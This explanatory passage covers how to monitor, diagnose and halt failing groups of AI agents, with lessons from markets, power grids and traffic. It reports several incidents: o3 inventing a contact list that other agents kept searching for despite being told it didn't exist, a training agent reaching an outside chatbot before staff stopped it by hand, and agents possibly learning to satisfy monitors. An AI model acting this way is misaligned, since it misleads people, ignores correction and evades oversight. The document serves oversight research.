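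The software that carries the agents' messages can do all this without involving the language models. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (2025) describes monitors that detect deadlocks by observing only each service's incoming and outgoing messages. It also gives a case in which a simpler method with forward-moving probes reports a deadlock for a service that isn't deadlocked. In general, such errors can occur because a probe checks waits one after another, and an early wait may have ended before the probe finishes.

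A circle proves a deadlock only if each agent needs everything it is waiting for. If the reviewer could use results from either the tester or an automatic test service, the service might still free all three. For such cases, *The combinatorics of resource sharing* replaces the circle with a stricter pattern called a *knot*, a set of waiting agents from which no chain of waiting leads out. A language-model agent that keeps asking for an answer isn't formally waiting, so the probe would stop at that agent and the monitor would need the measure for livelock instead.

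### Whether a group gives early warning

All these measures detect a failure that has begun. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed a more ambitious idea in *Nature* in 2009. As many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect known as *critical slowing down*. A simple model describes a system's distance x from its normal state:

x(next) = φ × x(now) + random noise

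The number φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. A tipping point of this kind occurs at φ = 1, where disturbances stop fading.

| φ | Steps until half a disturbance is gone | Variance, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The variance of the readings is 1 / (1 − φ²) times that of the noise, and the correlation between one reading and the next is φ. A monitor can therefore look for a rise in both without knowing how the system works. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues found both rising in laboratory yeast populations that they were pushing towards collapse.

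The service with retries shows when this helps. At 700 requests a second, it has 300 requests a second to spare and clears a backlog of 400 in 1.3 seconds. At 950, clearing the same backlog takes eight seconds. An operator who tracked recovery times would notice the margin shrinking as demand grew over several months. But the service is already vulnerable at 700, even though it recovers quickly from every small burst. The burst that traps it comes from outside, and nothing in the preceding hours would look unusual.

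Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that some ecological models, including chaotic ones, can shift abruptly without the usual warning signals. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Hastings studied the opposite error, false warnings, by simulating systems that could collapse purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they looked only at the systems that had collapsed, the standard indicators gave false warnings unusually often. A study that searches the records of past disasters for warning signs selects its cases in the same way, so it needs to check how often the signs appeared when no disaster followed.

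### The dispute over VPIN

Financial markets offer a well-known example of this problem. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that an indicator called VPIN had given warning of the 2010 flash crash. VPIN measures how one-sided trading is. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume and compares the volume that buyers initiated with the volume that sellers initiated:

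VPIN = Σ |buying − selling| / (n × V)

V is the volume of each bucket and n is the number of recent buckets, usually 50. If buyers initiate 600 of every 1,000 contracts and sellers 400, VPIN is 0.2. One-sided trading may mean that some traders know something the others don't, which can drive away the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash and reached a record before prices collapsed.

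Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash. In their tests, it did not improve predictions of volatility once they had accounted for trading volume and recent price swings. They blamed the way VPIN uses price changes to estimate how much volume is buying and how much is selling. If the price rises by one standard deviation during an interval, the method counts 84 percent of that interval's volume as buying. That alone produces an imbalance of 0.68, regardless of who initiated the trades. Turbulent prices therefore push VPIN up almost automatically. When Andersen and Bondarenko used more accurate records of who had initiated each trade, VPIN moved in nearly the opposite direction.

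The two sides exchanged replies in 2014 without agreeing. The critics' argument seems stronger, at least for building a monitor, because an indicator that mostly reflects current turbulence gives no additional warning. A new indicator for groups of AI agents should have to outperform simple ones, such as the number of requests and how much it varies.

### Why most alarms for a rare failure are false

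Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose that a group fails in one hour out of 10,000. The monitor catches 99 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal hours. Over a million hours, this gives:

| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Group is failing | 100 | 99 |
| Group is working normally | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is just under one in 100.

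Whether this false alarm rate is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. One group would produce a false alarm about every four days, and a person could check each one. Someone running 1,000 such groups would get ten false alarms an hour. If every alarm automatically shut down its group, the monitor would stop about 100 healthy groups for each failing one.

Requiring a second monitor to agree would make about half of the alarms real, provided that the two monitors make their mistakes independently. Two language models may make many of the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Pairing a language model with a simple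 count of completed work would probably work better than pairing two language models.

An operator can't learn from experience alone that a monitor catches 99 percent of failures, because a single group would take about 114 years to produce 100 failures. The operator can stage failures instead. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers this way, by slipping known bad cases into their work and counting how many they catch. The same method works for automatic monitors, although staged failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

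### Measuring coordination among language models

The measures so far each target one known mechanism. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests a more general way to check whether a group behaves as more than a collection of separate agents. The method looks for *synergy*, which is information that several agents provide only jointly. For example, suppose a lamp lights up when two tossed coins land on different sides. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but seeing both lets you work it out.

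In Riedl's main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each named a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding five, the sum jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so a group of identical agents tends to swing back and forth. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the first received only the rules, agents in the second also received a personality, and agents in the third received the rules, a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

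One test compares how well the group and its members predict the group's next error:

S = I(V_now; V_next) − Σ I(X_k,now; V_next)

V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions added together.

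S was positive on average in all three conditions, but the evidence from single groups was weak. Only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the usual 5 percent significance test, fewer than expected by chance. The result was strong only when Riedl pooled hundreds of runs. Pooling is enough to compare two prompts, but an operator needs to know about one particular group.

Another test measured how much better three agents together predict the group's error than the best pair among them. The gain was close to zero in the groups with personalities, with or without the extra instruction, and slightly positive in the groups that had only the rules, which otherwise showed little stable coordination. The experiment therefore found signs of synergy, but the most stable coordination came from pairs of agents aligned with the same group signal rather than from effects that appear only in larger subgroups.

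A high S is also not good or bad in itself. Neither synergy nor *redundancy*, the information that agents share, predicted on its own whether a group found the target. Groups did better when they had both. A low S is ambiguous because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that holds it, so ten agents copying one another can score as low as ten acting independently.

The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of agents. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes synergy as the test for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts, but notes that a full information decomposition is intractable for six or more agents. Checking only groups of three means 120 combinations for ten agents and 161,700 for a hundred.

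### Asking which agent caused the failure

After an alarm, an engineer usually wants to know which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can work this out from the logs. Three experts marked the *decisive error* in each of 184 failed runs, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This took them about 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers.

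Newer methods have improved on the first results:

| Study | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | All 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220 others, with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | 58 of the 184, from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | 126 of the 184, from automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |

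In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more complete records, and the investigating model identified the right step 30 percent of the time. This fell to 17 percent when they hid what each agent had read and how the system was set up, leaving only the agents' outputs. Rerunning the system from suspicious steps raised the rate to 33 percent. These figures assume that the investigating model knows the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, and without rerunning the system, it found the right step 26 percent of the time.

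*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) improved the method instead. Its program traces how an error travels from step to step and separately looks for loops in which agents keep acting without progress. Leaving out the search for loops cut the share of correctly identified steps from 50 to 33 percent in the automatically built systems, so looking for a group pattern helped even when the aim was to find a single source of failure. The best results used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, and stronger models may do better.

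However, more accurate methods can't help if the question has no answer. The definition of a decisive error assumes that correcting one agent's step would have saved the run, and that this step was a mistake. Emergent failures can violate both assumptions:

- **Too many answers.** If the coder, the reviewer or the tester had gone ahead without waiting, the deadlock would have ended. All three steps qualify equally, and choosing the earliest blames whoever happened to ask first.
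- **No answer.** If 70 agents use a service with room for 60, removing any one of them leaves 69. No single correction prevents the overload.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, and concludes that only the participating agents together can count as its cause. Better logs don't solve this, but they do help in cases such as one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent days searching for it. A record of the file's creator and source would have shown that a Claude agent had made it without any list to copy.

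*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes identifying a set of plausible causes, with reasons, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns every agent's action a share of the responsibility. For 70 identical agents, equal shares would be fair but wouldn't help an engineer decide what to repair. It would be more useful to rerun the episode with a different shared rule, such as one that spreads the requests over time, and see whether the overload disappears.

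### Who can see the group

A monitor can measure only what its owner can see. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues distinguishes three situations:

| Who governs the agents | What one organisation can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | All its agents' logs | Patterns that staff have no time to piece together |
| Several organisations with shared rules | Its own agents, and whatever the others agree to share | Patterns that span the organisations |
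| No common authority | Its own agents and other agents' public actions | Who runs the other agents, and how many there are |

If the coder, the reviewer and the tester belonged to three companies, each company would see only one agent waiting for a supplier or a customer. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents and logs that nobody can secretly alter, so that companies can join their records after an incident. Detecting a deadlock requires less, because a probe contains only three names and the companies could pass it along without revealing what their agents are working on. Overload and copying are harder to detect across companies because doing so requires totals for all the agents. The operator of a shared marketplace could collect these totals, but a single participant couldn't.

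Even counting agents is difficult when they have no common authority. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. If a thousand agents there make the same choice, they may be copying one another, or one person may control them all.

### Testing in stages

Since monitoring has these gaps, organisations also need to test groups before relying on them. In 2025 Reid and colleagues recommended moving from simulation towards real use in stages, so that early failures do little damage. The 2026 report adds that tests should begin in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions. It also recommends that testers introduce faults, such as late replies or tools that contradict each other, and measure whether the group contains them, amplifies them or recovers.

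The group-level measures belong in every stage, because a larger group of the same agents can behave differently from a smaller one. Each stage also shows how often the monitor raises false alarms in normal operation, which the operator needs to know before connecting the monitor to anything that can stop the group. The 2026 report advises against using monitoring scores to train the agents, since the agents might learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving better.

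When the agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation can run the whole group. Reid and colleagues propose joint tests in a shared environment. An organisation that can't arrange one can simulate its partners, for example with copies of its own agent, but those copies may be much more alike than the partners' real agents are. Even a good joint test goes out of date. A booking agent may pass in a market with a handful of competitors and six months later face dozens, trying to reserve the same few places.

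## Intervening in a failing collective

Suppose that dozens of booking agents want the same few hotel rooms, and each one asks again every second until it gets an answer. The hotel's reservation system stops responding and a monitor raises the alarm. Every agent is doing its job, so the hotel can't solve the problem by finding a culprit. It can still change how the agents interact, and the right change depends on the mechanism:

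| What to change | Example | Helps against | Can worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | A pause in trading | Fast positive feedback | Rushes before the pause and backlogs after it |
| Load | A limit on retries | Congestion collapse and metastable failure | Excess voltage, if the load is on a power grid |
| Connections | Splitting a power grid | Failure cascades and copying | Local shortages and missing information |
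| Mix of agents | Different models, or some random choices | Herding and deadlock | Miscoordination |
| A few members | One car that drives steadily | Traffic waves and deadlock | Manipulation by whoever controls those members |

### Market circuit breakers and the magnet effect

A *market circuit breaker* stops trading for a set time when prices move by a set amount. The pause interrupts programs that react to one another within fractions of a second and gives people time to check the news and place new orders. A five-second pause seems to have helped end the 2010 flash crash. US exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day.

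China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 index had lost 45 percent in three months of the previous year. Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe its effects in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. A move of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than 10 percent.

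Many people blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. Someone who needs to sell normally spreads the sales over several hours. If trading may halt at any moment, selling everything at once is safer, and these sales push the price towards the limit that triggers the halt.

The evidence for this in China is mixed. As the index approached a limit, Jian and colleagues found no increase in volatility or in the chance of a further fall from one moment to the next. But sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, did become more likely. This pattern was absent from a comparison period without circuit breakers, even though the index moved far enough to have triggered one. Demand for immediate trades rose near the limit while the supply of offers stayed about the same, which fits a rush to trade. The rule was in force for only four days, however, and other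 researchers have found no magnet effect on those days. Studies of other markets also disagree.

Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the trading halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to a new price. The Chinese regulator denied that the circuit-breaker rule was the main cause of the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

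Analysts told Fortune that the limits were too low and too close together, and the arithmetic supports them. After the first halt in China, a further fall of 2.1 percent closed the market for the day. In the US, prices have to fall another 6.5 percent after the first halt to trigger a second 15-minute pause. Traders also have much more reason to rush if they risk being shut out until the next day than if they risk losing 15 minutes. Similarly, AI agents that know when a job queue will close would have less reason to submit everything early if the pause were short.

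### Cutting the load below normal

Pausing an overloaded service makes the overload worse if requests keep arriving. The service in the earlier retry example normally gets 700 requests a second, so a one-minute pause would leave at least 42,000 waiting.

Limiting retries reduces the load itself, which three retries per request had raised to 2,800 attempts a second. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes a budget under which a client program stops retrying once retries make up 10 percent of its requests. If every client did this, 700 new requests a second would produce at most 778 attempts, and the queue would shrink.

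The retry budget does little harm in normal operation. If one attempt in ten fails for an unrelated reason, such as a dropped connection, clients need about 78 retries a second, which is just within the budget. In a bigger disturbance, some requests fail because the budget blocks a retry that would have succeeded.

Random delays address a different problem, identical clients retrying at the same moment. Suppose that 1,000 clients lose their connection together and the service can reconnect 100 a second. If each client waits exactly ten seconds, all 1,000 return together. If each picks a random wait of up to 20 seconds, the average wait is still ten seconds, but only about 50 return each second. But delays don't reduce the total number of attempts. If every request keeps failing, the service still ends up receiving 2,800 attempts a second, no matter how long the clients wait between them.

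*Load shedding* means refusing some requests immediately so that the service can answer the rest in time. It works only if refusing takes little work. If a refusal takes a tenth of the work of an answer, the service can answer 800 of the 2,800 attempts each second and refuse the other 2,000. Only 700 new requests arrive each second, so the service catches up.

Without such measures, operators may have to cut demand far below its normal level. In the example, the queue shrinks only if new requests fall below 250 a second, and it shrinks slowly if they fall just below that rate. Suppose 18,000 requests are waiting. If operators admit 240 new requests a second, these produce 960 attempts a second, and clearing the queue takes seven and a half minutes. If they admit only 100 a second, it takes 30 seconds. But in that time they turn away 18,000 new requests, and if these all return at once, the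 overload starts again. The service has room for only 300 extra requests a second, so it needs at least a minute to take them back.

Load shedding can also harm a power grid whose voltage is too high, as Spain's was in April 2025, because lines tend to raise the voltage further when they carry less load.

### Splitting the group

Splitting a network limits how far a failure can spread, but it also stops the parts from helping one another. Suppose four regions each keep reserve power for swings in demand, and the swings in each region have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. To cover swings of up to two standard deviations, each region needs 20 megawatts on its own, or 80 in total. If the regions share their reserves and their swings are independent, the combined standard deviation is 20 megawatts, so they need 40 in total, half as much as when separated. Connections also help after a failure.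 When the Iberian grid collapsed, engineers restarted it partly with power from France and Morocco.

A moderate number of links between networks may be best. In 2012 Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht modelled two networks that could pass excess load to each other. Adding a few links between them reduced the largest cascades in each network, because each could take some of the other's load, but with many links large cascades became more common again, because each network also received the other's excess.

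Splitting a collective into separate groups can also limit copying. In the earlier example of an information cascade, a large group settles on the wrong choice about 29 percent of the time. If five groups decide separately and then follow the majority, they are wrong about 14 percent of the time. Hemmatian and colleagues describe a less strict separation, in which people first explore a problem independently and then gradually form more connections to pool what they have found. Such groups can do better than groups with any fixed set of connections.

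However, splitting the group is harmful when the agents need one another's facts, as in the evacuation task where each agent knew about a different danger. An agent waiting for an answer from the other side of the split will also keep waiting, so the split can leave a slow group stuck.

### Adding diversity or randomness

If agents fail together because they are alike, an obvious remedy is to make them different. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking which agents share a model, training data or style of prompt, and replacing some of them. But it also describes the limits of this remedy. The AI Village agents that searched for an invented list of contacts came from different companies, yet the false belief spread among them because they could all see the same misleading file.

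Hemmatian and colleagues report that different ways of thinking help a group up to a point, after which the differences mainly add friction. Drivers who follow different conventions are an extreme case of this friction. Johnson found that diversity can also increase overload when a resource is scarce.

A little randomness can help a group that is stuck. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis asked people in networks of 20 to choose colours different from their neighbours'. Players could see only their neighbours, so a group could get stuck in an arrangement that looked good to most of them but left a few conflicts. The researchers added three bots to some networks. When the bots had central positions and chose at random 10 percent of the time, the groups' median solution time fell by 55.6 percent. Bots that chose at random 30 percent of the time brought no comparable benefit. The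 random choices probably helped by disturbing arrangements that the players would otherwise have kept, but too much randomness would also disturb good ones.

### Steering through a few members

Changing one agent is sometimes enough to fix a failing collective. Raphael Stern and colleagues (2018) repeated the ring-road experiment in Arizona with more than 20 cars on a 260-metre circular track, and stop-and-go waves appeared as before. The researchers then had one car drive close to the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead sped up, the controlled car let a gap open. When the car ahead braked, the controlled car had room to slow down gently, so the drivers behind it no longer had to brake hard.

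Across the experiments, the controlled car cut the variation in speed by about half. Braking fell from about nine times per kilometre to at most 2.5, and to almost zero in some runs. Fuel use fell by up to 40 percent. In one experiment a trained human driver followed a similar strategy, so the effect came from the driving rule rather than automation.

The more strongly cars amplify a disturbance, the fewer of them one controlled car can compensate for. If the controlled car removes 90 percent of each swing in speed, it can offset about 47 cars that each amplify the swing by 5 percent, but only 11 that each amplify it by 23 percent, as the adaptive cruise control sedans did on average.

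In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea in rush-hour traffic, with 100 controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Nathan Lichtlé and colleagues reported in 2025 that speeds varied less near these cars and that traffic around them used roughly 15 to 20 percent less energy. This result is less certain than the ring-road one, because motorway traffic changes from day to day and the researchers had to estimate fuel use from camera recordings. Other drivers can also move into the gap that a controlled car needs, which can't happen on a single-lane ring.

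Changing what one agent does can also break a deadlock. Database software usually does this by cancelling one of the waiting tasks, which releases the resources that task holds and lets the others finish. The cancelled task then has to start again. If the software cancelled all the deadlocked tasks and restarted them together, they could easily block one another again. If it always cancelled the same task, that task would never finish.

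This kind of influence can also do harm. One straggler led ants out of Beebe's mill, but a committed minority can turn a group of language models towards a convention it prefers. Anyone who gives a few agents the power to steer a group therefore has to protect them especially well.

### Stopping a group of AI agents

Removing one AI agent barely reduces an overload that many agents contribute to, and in other failures the cause may be outside the agents. The AI Village's operators eventually banned o3, the model that had invented the contact list, after it had spread false information for months. Banning it when the search began would have left the misleading file in place. The agents also kept searching after people repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist.

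Retraining one agent can fail for a similar reason. In the naming game, if an agent with an empty memory joins a group that has already settled on a letter, it meets only partners who use that letter, so it soon has good reason to use it too.

Stopping every agent at once can leave shared work half done. If the operator stops a booking agent after it has cancelled a traveller's old hotel room but before it has reserved the new one, the traveller has nowhere to sleep. Another stopped agent may be holding a room that nobody else can book. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks, so that operators can return the agents to the last state known to be good. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't recall an email or undo a sale by another company. If there is time, it is safer to block new tasks first, let agents finish steps that belong together, and then stop them.

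A stop order also has to reach all the agents. An agent that has started others may shut down and leave them running unsupervised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the remedy recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the order on to those it started. It also recommends time limits, so that an agent stops by itself if the order never reaches it, and caps on how many agents can run at once.

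The time available to intervene depends on how fast the failure spreads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if the control system itself fails. Thirty-five seconds is fast for a large organisation, but the Iberian grid separated completely from France only 27 seconds after losing the transformer near Granada.

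Detection and decisions usually take longer than the halt itself. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September, before OpenAI announced the 35-second system. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes later, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes after that. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The incident involved only one agent, so it is useful here only for its timing.

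The table shows how much a group failure would grow in the time each kind of response takes, if the number of affected agents kept doubling at a steady rate:

| Doubling time | 35-second halt alone | September's alert and acknowledgement, then a 35-second halt | September's actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 128 times | Every agent | Every agent |
| 1 minute | 1.5 times | 49,000 times | Every agent |
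| 10 minutes | 1.04 times | 2.9 times | 75,000 times |
| 1 hour | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 6.5 times |

If a failure doubles every ten minutes, shortening the halt below 35 seconds would gain almost nothing, but a quicker alert would help a great deal. If it doubles every five seconds, no person can decide in time, so the stop has to be automatic. When failures are rare, most automatic stops will be false alarms, which is a reason to begin with a short pause that does little harm if unnecessary.

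### Who may order a halt

When one organisation owns all the agents, its staff can stop them. Reid and colleagues advise giving the people who review agents' work explicit authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or withdraw access to tools. Without that authority, reviewers can approve actions but can't intervene when something goes wrong.

When the agents have several owners, each owner can stop only its own agents. Stopping them may protect that owner but make things harder for the others, as with the generators that disconnected in Spain. A platform's operator can ban an agent, but only from that platform. No single authority can stop all the agents on the open internet.

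Lawmakers have focused on single powerful models. In the US, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026.

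The bill is poorly suited to emergent failure. It defines a loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But each booking agent does exactly what its developer intended, and many such agents could run on models too cheap for the bill to cover. Stan also reports doubts that a switch would be enough even for one large model, because such models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them.

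A rival proposal from Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, but another senator blocked it in September. California's governor signed an executive order on AI the same month. It doesn't require a shutoff, but CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that it asks experts to consider one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". That wording covers work left half-finished, but the requirement applies to each system separately and doesn't settle who may stop a group of systems with different owners.

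Whoever runs the shared resource can often intervene most effectively. A stock exchange can pause trading without asking each trader, and a hotel can refuse repeated requests without knowing who sent them. But if agents from three companies are waiting for one another, there may be no shared resource to close. In that case, the companies need to have agreed in advance whose agent gives way.
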